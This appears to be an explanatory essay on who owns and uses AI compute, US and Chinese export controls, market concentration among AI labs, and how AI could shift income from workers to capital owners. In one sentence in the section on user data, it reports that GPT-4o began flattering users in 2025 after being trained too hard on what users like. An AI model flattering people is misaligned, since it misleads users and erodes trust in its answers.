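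Nvidia's more recent sales suggest the increase may be slowing. Hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of data center equipment in the quarter to October, 71 percent more than a year earlier, but other customers bought $47.5 billion, 195 percent more. The hyperscale share of these sales fell from about 69 percent to 56 percent. Nvidia's category may not match Epoch's five companies exactly, and it leaves out the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves.

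### Who uses it

The companies that build the best-known models use much less computing power than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch converted the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By then the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI's share was 11 percent. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was 14 percent.

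| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

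*Estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).*

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, less than 40 percent of 16 million. The rest of the 16 million runs smaller labs' models, open-weight models, and systems that have little to do with chatbots, such as the software that picks posts for an Instagram feed. The medians leave out the computers on which Microsoft and other cloud companies serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch thinks including them would add roughly 25 percent to each lab's total.

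A lab that rents can control a lot of computing power for as long as its lease lasts. Anthropic's lease of a data center from Musk's company covers the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, roughly half of what that company used at the end of 2025. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site, and Epoch suspects that the price includes a large premium. The price of renting a chip by the hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Owners of computing power can therefore charge some premium to labs that are short of it, and a lab whose lease runs out has to pay the new price or use less computing power.

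The labs' share could grow quickly. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. Epoch doubts that the chip industry could sustain this, since AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year and each generation of models costs more to train. If it did, a few labs would decide how most of the world's AI compute is used, though other companies would still own the data centers and chips.

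### American control over chips

More than 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the share is growing, according to Understanding AI, which relies on Epoch. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the US share at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. A government can tax, inspect or shut down data centers on its own soil. The American government also has power over many data centers abroad, because it claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A company needs a US license to send an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China.

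The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later to stop Nvidia from designing chips that fell just below them, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. In December 2025 President Trump partly reversed this policy by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The plan included a 25 percent fee for the US government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

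The controls have greatly reduced China's official purchases. Epoch's median estimate is that Chinese customers have openly bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022, around 2 percent of what the whole industry sold. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of confidential licensing data, which made the size of the unmet demand clearer. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the government approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Few of the approved chips arrived. In July a Commerce Department official said that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s.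 The 3.4 million chips requested were more than eight times what Chinese customers had openly bought from Nvidia since 2022, though applications overstate demand if buyers ask for more than they expect to get.

Besides buying Huawei's chips, Chinese companies have gotten around the controls by smuggling in American chips and by renting them abroad. Epoch estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, possibly more than Nvidia sold there officially. Most seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. In one case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million. Renting was legal, and a Chinese company could use American chips in a data center in Singapore or Malaysia without importing them.

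A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes most of that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license for chips they know will go into a data center anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is the combined speed of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and linked data centers count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also need a new license if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Exporters must check who the data center's customers are and who owns them.

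Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for their own purchases, with an exception for companies based in the US. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the same rule removes the control on the trained parameters of the most capable AI models. American policy therefore now focuses on computing power rather than on the models.

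The US government's influence over Nvidia has extended beyond exports to who runs the company, regardless of who owns its shares. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that the board brought him back about a week later, with input from senior officials and after Trump had publicly called for his return. Trump and his vice president stepped in partly because they saw Huang as a defender of American open-weight models, according to people cited by Head Topics.

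### Chinese control over minerals

China answered the chip controls with controls on metals. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the first clause of a December 2024 notice bans exports to the US military of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The second clause generally bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the US and tightens checks on graphite. China also began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025 and broadened the requirement that October.

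China suspended the second clause in November 2025, after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension until January 27, 2027. A similar pause covers the additional rare-earth controls until January 10. The ban on military use and the general licensing requirements remain in force, according to an analyst cited in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China can therefore see who applies for these metals and slow any shipment without announcing a new ban.

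The clearest result so far is political. Chinese export controls helped pressure Washington into backing down in the 2025 trade war, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. A material's price is a poor guide to the power that comes from controlling its supply. A chipmaker spends so little on gallium that even a tenfold price increase would hardly change what a chip costs, but a plant that cannot get any has to stop. China has also threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on remote access. Each country controls something the other cannot quickly replace, and this has restrained both.

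### How long a hold on a material lasts

China's ban on gallium exports to the United States lasted about eleven months before the truce, which was not long enough to shift production. In 2025 China still made 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. Trump said in November 2026 that the US would catch up in rare earths within ten months, but Freedom Bunker calls that overly optimistic and reports that China should keep its dominance until at least 2030.

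China's 2010 restrictions on rare-earth exports suggest why replacement is so slow. Prices rose several-fold but collapsed within about two years, as buyers used less and mines opened or reopened in other countries. Some of those mines then failed, and much of the ore from the others still went to China for refining. Buyers can often cut their use of a material within a couple of years, but a new refinery has to stay in business when prices fall again. A country that restricts exports and then eases the restrictions can make such an investment unprofitable before it pays off. China's latest suspension is for only two months, so investors face similar uncertainty.

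The American hold on chips has lasted four years, and the volume of Chinese license applications suggests that China's own chips have not yet replaced Nvidia's. The export controls could shorten that hold, because they guarantee Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But a leading chip plant, unlike a refinery, needs EUV machines, which China cannot buy because the Netherlands does not license their export there.

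Even temporary control of the chip supply could have lasting effects on AI. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch doubts that this pace will continue for four years, but if it did, total compute would grow more than a hundredfold. Nearly all the computing power in use at the end would then have gone to buyers who could get chips during those four years.

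## Market power and how long a lead in AI lasts

A few companies hold most of the world's AI chips, which gives them a head start. To gain an unprecedented share of income or power, they would also have to stay ahead. Economists and lawyers disagree about how likely that is, and they focus mostly on the market for trained models.

A company has market power when it can raise its prices or lower its quality without losing most of its customers to rivals. It may get that power by buying competitors or holding a patent. In some industries, costs alone are enough to give a company market power.

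### When one firm is cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, the condition is

*C*(*Q₁* + *Q₂*) < *C*(*Q₁*) + *C*(*Q₂*)

for every way of splitting the output between two firms. High fixed costs and low running costs produce this pattern, and AI has both. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $50 a year.

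| Customers | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, two firms | Cost per customer, one firm | Cost per customer, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $2 billion | $3 billion | $100 | $150 |
| 400 million | $21 billion | $22 billion | $52.50 | $55 |

One firm can serve each market at a lower cost than two, so both markets are natural monopolies. But a second training run raises total costs by half in the small market and by less than 5 percent in the large one. Most of the large market's 400 million customers would probably accept paying an extra $2.50 a year to have two companies competing for them.

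Two rivals with identical models each gain by undercutting the other as long as the price is above $50, but at $50 neither recovers the billion dollars it spent on training. Eventually one of them leaves the market, unless their products differ enough that customers won't switch to save a few dollars.

The example also assumes that a firm can keep expanding at the same cost. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once it is running at full capacity, a competitor may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first owner could. AI companies face a similar limit while chips are scarce, because a lab that has run out of computing power cannot serve its next customer for $50.

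### Training costs and fast followers

Korinek and Vipra argue that the AI market tends toward concentration, and their first reason is training costs. When they wrote in 2024, spending on computing power for the most capable models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that trend continued, models would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If the cost of a model grows faster than the market for it, the market can support fewer and fewer companies.

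Korinek and Vipra changed their view of competition among leading AI labs. The first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), found that the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly, with intense competition only behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then far ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and competition at the frontier was intense too. On a leaderboard based on users' side-by-side comparisons, OpenAI's best model had only a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth-ranked lab's best model. Korinek and Vipra left open whether investment costs or expected profits would grow faster.

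Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs look small next to revenue. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, in a year when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue. They also argue that fast followers can match a leading model some months later at a fraction of the cost, because better techniques halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months, and because a model's performance rises only slowly with the computing power that goes into it.

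Performance rises slowly with computing power, following a power law. If performance were proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.1, for example, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing power. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still reach 79 percent of the leader's performance.

The halving of costs saves a follower about 40 percent after six months and 65 percent after a year, so it cannot alone make following cheap within six months. Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. A company that follows within six months therefore has to accept a somewhat worse model, and how much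 revenue it loses depends on how much extra customers will pay for the best one. They may pay nothing extra for a better model to summarize a document, but a bank defending itself against hackers who use the leading model could pay a great deal more.

Newcomers have reached the frontier before. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had far more money and computing power than any startup, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Musk's xAI reached third place on the leaderboard 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, but few people can spend that much.

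### User data

Legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman give another reason to expect concentration. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that the first company in a market gets the most recent and relevant data from its customers, uses the data to improve its model, and so attracts more customers. Google's search engine and Facebook grew through similar feedback loops. If the effect is strong, even a small early lead becomes hard to overcome.

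Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data still matters much. Until late 2024, labs improved their models mostly by training them on more human-written text. Now they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem, say, many times, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The supply of good problems and virtual environments to practice in limits progress, and engineers build both without help from users. Training too hard on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

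Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favor the company that is behind if each batch of data helps less than the last. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, using a mathematical model based on the ratio of how strongly new data improves a system to how fast old data loses its value. The market favors competition below a critical ratio and tips toward natural monopoly above it. The paper places today's industry above the threshold because user feedback and machine-generated data now matter more than fixed public datasets.

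That classification is doubtful for machine-generated data, which a lab can produce without customers, though it needs computing power and engineers to design the problems. Training in built environments may therefore weaken the advantage of having many users and strengthen the advantage of owning chips. User data could also regain importance as AI agents take on practical jobs. Goldstein and Salib concede that a model learning an electrician's work might have to watch and direct real people.

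Customers tend to stay with one model, which also protects a leader. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for one chatbot has little reason to pay for a second, and a company that has built its software around one model has to rebuild part of it to switch. But models differ in style and strengths, so some customers will pay for several.

### Chips, cloud and models under one owner

The argument that the AI market will become concentrated is stronger when it includes the companies that supply the labs. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and puts them into products that billions of people already use. Such a company can favor its own model or charge a rival lab more for computing power. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use the contract to stifle OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models. OpenAI has since added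 Oracle and CoreWeave as providers, so a lab with enough customers can reduce such dependence.

Smaller companies find it harder to switch cloud providers. Narechania and Sitaraman report that providers sometimes charge customers for taking their data elsewhere, and that some businesses would not switch even for a 20 percent discount. They also doubt that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, solve the problem. Anyone who runs such a model at scale still needs the same chips and, usually, one of the same three or four cloud providers.

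Goldstein and Salib do not really answer this part of the argument, because they analyze only the market for models and take no position on the future of the chip and cloud markets. Joint ownership can also help customers, since a single owner of a chip company and a cloud company may charge less than the two would if each added its own large markup. Even so, a finding that the model market has no monopoly leaves most of the concern about chips and clouds unresolved.

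### Thin margins or temporary monopolies

Even if leaders do earn high profits for a while, Goldstein and Salib think that may be good. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, economists who won the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on growth through innovation. Aghion and Howitt argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need better products and have enough market power to profit from them. Patents deliberately give inventors some of that market power. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may already be near the best balance, with about four companies at the frontier and followers who take away their profits within months.

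In their scenario for 2045, by contrast, four AI companies take in $10 trillion each and keep only 1 percent as profit. The scenario assumes that the world economy grows 10 percent a year, as South Korea's and China's did in recent decades, and that the four companies have automated about 6 percent of it.

These two pictures are hard to combine. In the thin-margin world, prices barely cover the cost of running the models, leaving each company about $100 billion a year to pay for training and reward its investors. If staying at the frontier costs more than that, some of the four have to drop out, and the rest can charge more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI, though part of that pays for answering customers. Huge revenues with thin margins could last only if training stays cheap relative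 to sales, or if investors keep accepting poor returns.

### Prices, revenue and open-weight models in 2026

Prices are the clearest evidence for the competitive view. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief, finds that the price of using a language model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. The number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47. Eight of them now offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two companies three years earlier, and a company typically keeps that position for only a few months. Total bills can still rise, since an AI agent uses far more text per task than a chatbot.

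ICLE, a research center skeptical of antitrust intervention, argues in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* that several years of investigations have found neither durable market power nor demonstrable harm. But low prices today are weak evidence about later prices. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also competed fiercely and lost large sums for years before one or two survivors began to collect monopoly profits. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes the discounts of up to 75 percent that AI companies offered in mid-2026 as a bet that the AI market will end up the same way.

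AI revenue is more concentrated than one would expect from the number of developers. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year and $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. That is about 30 percent of the $345 billion rate for all AI sales in October. If the two had kept growing at the same pace until October, their share would have been closer to 40 percent. The comparison is rough because industry totals may count a dollar twice when a cloud company resells a lab's model.

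At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models brought in 69 percent of spending on generative AI, counting Microsoft's sales of them, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. By 2026 Anthropic had nearly caught up. So OpenAI lost much of its lead within three years, but to another well-funded American lab.

The figures also help answer the question that Korinek and Vipra left open. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and threefold at OpenAI. Their combined revenue was growing 7.5-fold a year. For now the market is growing faster than the cost of competing in it, as Goldstein and Salib expected. Competing still costs tens of billions of dollars a year, which leaves room for several companies of this size but not many.

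Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. That lag is shorter than the six months Goldstein and Salib assume. But the lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that in hacking and cyberdefense the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what closed models could do six to seven months earlier. A lab could therefore earn large profits in that field even while competition makes ordinary chatbots cheap.

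### AI that speeds up AI research

Leads could also grow because AI now helps to build AI, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones, which widens its lead as long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. This loop doesn't depend on user data or the number of customers.

METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely.

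Google had reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google's AI lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The companies may be measuring different things, or Google may have been a little behind.

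Suppose a leader is four months ahead and then doubles its speed while its follower keeps its old pace. After a year, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from 4 months' worth of progress to 16. The follower is then where the leader was eight months earlier, so the lag in calendar time has only doubled while the gap in capability has quadrupled. Epoch AI reports the position of open-weight models as a lag in months, which therefore understates how far ahead the leaders are whenever progress accelerates.

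A speed-up that every lab shares has a weaker effect on the lead. If leader and follower both go twice as fast, the gap in abilities stays the same, but the follower reaches the leader's current level in half the time. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on coding agents roughly every month, so Anthropic is not the only lab using AI to speed up its research. Followers can also use AI for research, but only the models they have access to.

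### Models that outsiders cannot use

Labs do not release everything they build. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Later that month, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would pause general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

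Safety is a reasonable motive for such limits, but they can still lengthen a lead. Some followers train their models on the answers of leading models, as the developers of the early open model Alpaca did, and they can't do this with a model that a lab keeps to itself. Secrecy also hides the size of the lead, because measurements like Epoch AI's can compare only models that outsiders can test. But a lab that holds a model back gives up sales, so doing this makes commercial sense only if the model is very useful inside the company.

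Selective access also gives some business customers an advantage over others. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. The OECD warns that such arrangements may now favor large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. If a bank gets a much better model six months before its rivals, it could win customers who stay even after the rivals get the same model.

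*Agentic Inequality* (2025) extends this concern to everyone who uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It distinguishes users by whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Earlier technologies such as the personal computer mostly helped people do their own work, but agents may compete with one another directly. When a tenant's agent negotiates with a landlord's, the side with the better agent can gain money at the other's expense. According to the paper, agents could also narrow existing gaps, and cheap open-weight models make that more likely. For example, a free agent that drafts a competent legal letter is most helpful to people who could never afford a lawyer.

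### Standard Oil

Standard Oil is the best-known American case of a company that came to dominate an industry and later lost part of its share. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in 1870 with about a tenth of the country's oil refining. Early in 1872 it bought 22 of its 26 Cleveland competitors within about two months. Rockefeller had just joined the South Improvement Company, a secret scheme in which railroads would raise freight rates for everyone but pay members a rebate, even on oil their competitors shipped. Protests ended the scheme before any oil was shipped under it, but the threat helped persuade rivals to sell. Standard then used its volume to win lower freight rates, bought refiners in other cities, and built or acquired most of the pipelines. By about 1880 it controlled roughly 90 percent of American refining.

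Economies of scale explain some of Standard Oil's market share, since large refineries cost less to run per gallon. But it got most of its share by buying competitors and controlling transport, which every refiner needed. John McGee, an economist who studied the trial record in 1958, concluded that Standard rarely sold at a loss to ruin a rival, because buying the rival was cheaper. Similarly, in 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI lab Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology, which gave it much of what a purchase would have. Access to chips and data centers now matters in AI as access to railroads and pipelines did in oil.

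Kerosene, then the main oil product, became cheaper as Standard Oil gained its monopoly. A gallon cost about 30 cents in 1869, 10 cents in 1874 and under 6 cents in 1897, a much steeper fall than that of prices in general. But most of the decline came before 1880, while Standard was still buying up the industry and refiners had far more capacity than they needed. Later savings went partly to the owners. The business historian Alfred Chandler reports in *Scale and Scope* (1990) that between 1884 and 1885 the company's average refining cost fell from 0.53 to 0.45 cents a gallon while its profit rose from 0.53 to 1.00 cents. Monopoly profits can therefore grow while prices fall, and the 80 percent fall in AI prices does not rule this out.

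Standard Oil's share of refining fell to about 65 percent by 1911. A huge oil strike at Spindletop in Texas in 1901 gave rise to Gulf and Texaco, and Texas's hostility to trusts kept Standard from buying up the new field. Demand was also moving from kerosene to gasoline and fuel oil, where Standard was less dominant. Competition wore down the monopoly, as Goldstein and Salib would predict, but it took about 30 years and a new source of crude oil outside Standard's control. Companies trailing in AI have taken months to match a leading model, but getting a new source of chips could take them much longer.

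The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies. Shareholders received a proportional stake in each one, so Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of every successor. Their share prices rose sharply as demand for gasoline grew and investors learned how profitable the companies were. His fortune grew from roughly $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. For some years the successors mostly kept to their own regions and competed little.

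A breakup splits control of an industry but doesn't change who owns it. If a court separated Google's AI lab from its cloud business, Google's shareholders would own both companies. The order might give rival labs fairer access to computing power and prevent one board from deciding too much, but it would not directly reduce the concentration of wealth.

### How a bust can concentrate an industry

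Railroads became concentrated in a different way, as stronger owners took over bankrupt lines. Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in American railroad construction between 1869 and 1896. In the early 1870s, spending reached $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of GDP. Many lines went bankrupt when the Panic of 1873 cut off credit. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage. J. P. Morgan's syndicate reorganized some of the bankrupt companies.

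Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust could concentrate the AI industry further unless regulators act first. His argument does not depend on AI being a natural monopoly, since a shortage of cash can remove even efficient competitors. The five hyperscalers' third-quarter capital spending, annualized, equals about 2.8 percent of US GDP, although some of that money goes abroad. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other profitable businesses to fall back on, but a lab that depends on new investment might have to sell itself to one of them if investors lost confidence.

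A crash would also hurt the likely buyers, however. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, points out that cloud companies own stakes in the labs that rent their data centers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If the labs' value collapsed, the cloud companies would lose both paper profits and some of their best customers. The assets would also be worth less to a buyer, because AI chips go out of date within a few years, whereas rails lasted for decades. Open-weight models could survive a crash better, because their files remain available to everyone even if the company that trained them fails.

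### Antitrust and price regulation

American antitrust law forbids getting or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals, and it restricts mergers that would substantially reduce competition. It allows a monopoly that a company earns with a better product. A lab can therefore lawfully lead by having better models, even if AI research makes its lead permanent. A cloud company that refuses computing power to a rival lab might violate antitrust law.

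Narechania and Sitaraman consider antitrust too slow. Cases deal with one company at a time and take years, and courts have narrowed several of the relevant doctrines over the past 40 years. They prefer rules that apply in advance, as in telecommunications and electricity. A government could keep cloud companies out of the model business, require them to treat all customers equally, regulate their prices, or offer a public alternative.

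Price regulation is the traditional remedy for a natural monopoly. In the example with 400 million customers, a regulator would allow one company and hold its price to $52.50, so customers would get the savings from a single training run without paying monopoly prices. That works for a water company, whose costs and product change slowly. In AI, the cost of a given quality halves every eight months, so a price based on last year's costs would be far too high. Goldstein and Salib add that the regulator would have to specify the product, though leading experts disagree about how to make AI better. They would rather let many companies try different approaches, most of which will fail. Regulation can also outlive its purpose, as it did for railroads after trucks began to compete with them in the 1920s.

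These objections are strong for models but weaker for the computing power behind them. Regulators could require a cloud company to offer rival labs the same terms as its own lab without having to forecast the technology. Sharma wants antitrust authorities to make the cloud companies give up their stakes in the labs. A January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, describes how these investments tie promising labs to the companies they might otherwise displace. If the companies gave up these stakes, however, some labs might lose their main source of money, and there might be fewer labs.

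Korinek and Vipra suggest limits on exclusive contracts, stronger powers to stop acquisitions before they happen, and quick access for outsiders to the leading labs' best tools. Such access would directly weaken the research feedback loop, but it conflicts with the reasons for restricting dangerous models. A rule could limit access to competitors and researchers vetted by someone other than the lab.

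## The division of income between workers and owners of capital

Competition among AI companies would keep their profits down, but it would not save the jobs of workers replaced by cheaper machines. As machines become more capable and numerous, the share of national income that goes to capital rather than to workers may rise. Whether it does depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines replace workers.

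### Complements and substitutes

Trammell and Patel explain the idea with a desert in which a few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. Any owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but the extra water lowers the price for every owner. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that they earn less in total than when water was scarce, even though they sell more of it. The people who drink the water benefit instead.

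If each machine needs a worker to run it, capital and labor are complements, and building more machines raises wages while making each machine less valuable. Robots that could build, run and repair one another would instead be substitutes for labor. They would not lose value as their numbers grew, so their owners' total income would keep growing.

Let *s* be the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, companies respond by using about *s* percent more machines per worker. If *s* is constant, and workers and machines each earn what the last one hired adds to output, then

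*capital income / labor income = (b/(1 − b)) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)*

Here *b* is the starting capital share and *K*/*L* is capital per worker as a multiple of its starting level. The exponent is negative when *s* is below 1, so the capital share falls as capital per worker grows. When *s* is above 1, the exponent is positive and the share rises.

Suppose the capital share starts at one third, so that owners receive half as much as workers, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. With *s* at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so owners now receive 0.5/100, or 0.005, times as much as workers, a capital share of about 0.5 percent. With *s* at 2, the exponent is one half, so owners receive 0.5 × 10, or five, times as much as workers, a capital share of about 83 percent.

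| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Output per worker | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.87 | 20% | 3.4 times | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 1.6 | 74% | 12 times | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4.0 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 times | unchanged |

*Effects of a hundredfold rise in capital per worker with unchanged technology, relative to the starting level.*

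Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If capital grows a hundredfold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, workers' share drops from 67 to 17 percent, but their wages quadruple because output grows sixteenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same increase in capital cuts the owners' total income by 98 percent. Workers gain nothing only when machines are perfect substitutes for them.

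### Estimates from the past

Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2019) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run figure for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Trammell and Patel add that among the most advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

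What inventors work on also suggests that capital cannot yet easily replace labor. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 equally capable robots, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would mainly try to improve the robots. In practice, most innovations save labor, which suggests that labor is what limits production. If capital could already replace labor easily, each new technology would also permanently raise the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

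Piketty disagrees, and in his 2013 book he put the elasticity between 1.3 and 1.6 over the long run. His evidence is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-20th century than before or since, and that the capital share was lower then too. If the elasticity were below 1, the capital share should have been higher. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who adjusted for depreciation and the changing prices of capital goods, left out housing because it doesn't help people work, and found that the pattern reverses.

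*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, supports Piketty with an estimated elasticity of about 1.25, based on differences between countries in how fast investment goods became cheaper. Most of the evidence is still against him. But all these estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, so we can learn little from them about machines that don't.

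### Automating one task after another

Even if individual tasks remain complements, capital can become a substitute for labor in the economy as a whole as machines take over more tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task people can do. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. In the model, machines can do every task up to a level of difficulty that rises over time, and the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

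One unit of capital can do as much work on an automated task as one worker. Workers stay scarce, and their wages high, as long as capital per worker is greater than the ratio of automated tasks to tasks that still need people. That ratio is 4 when machines can do 80 percent of tasks and 99 when they can do 99 percent. Below that ratio, there are too few machines to do all the automated tasks, so people do some of them. Those workers can earn only as much as the machines that could replace them, and competition for jobs pulls everyone's wage down to that level.

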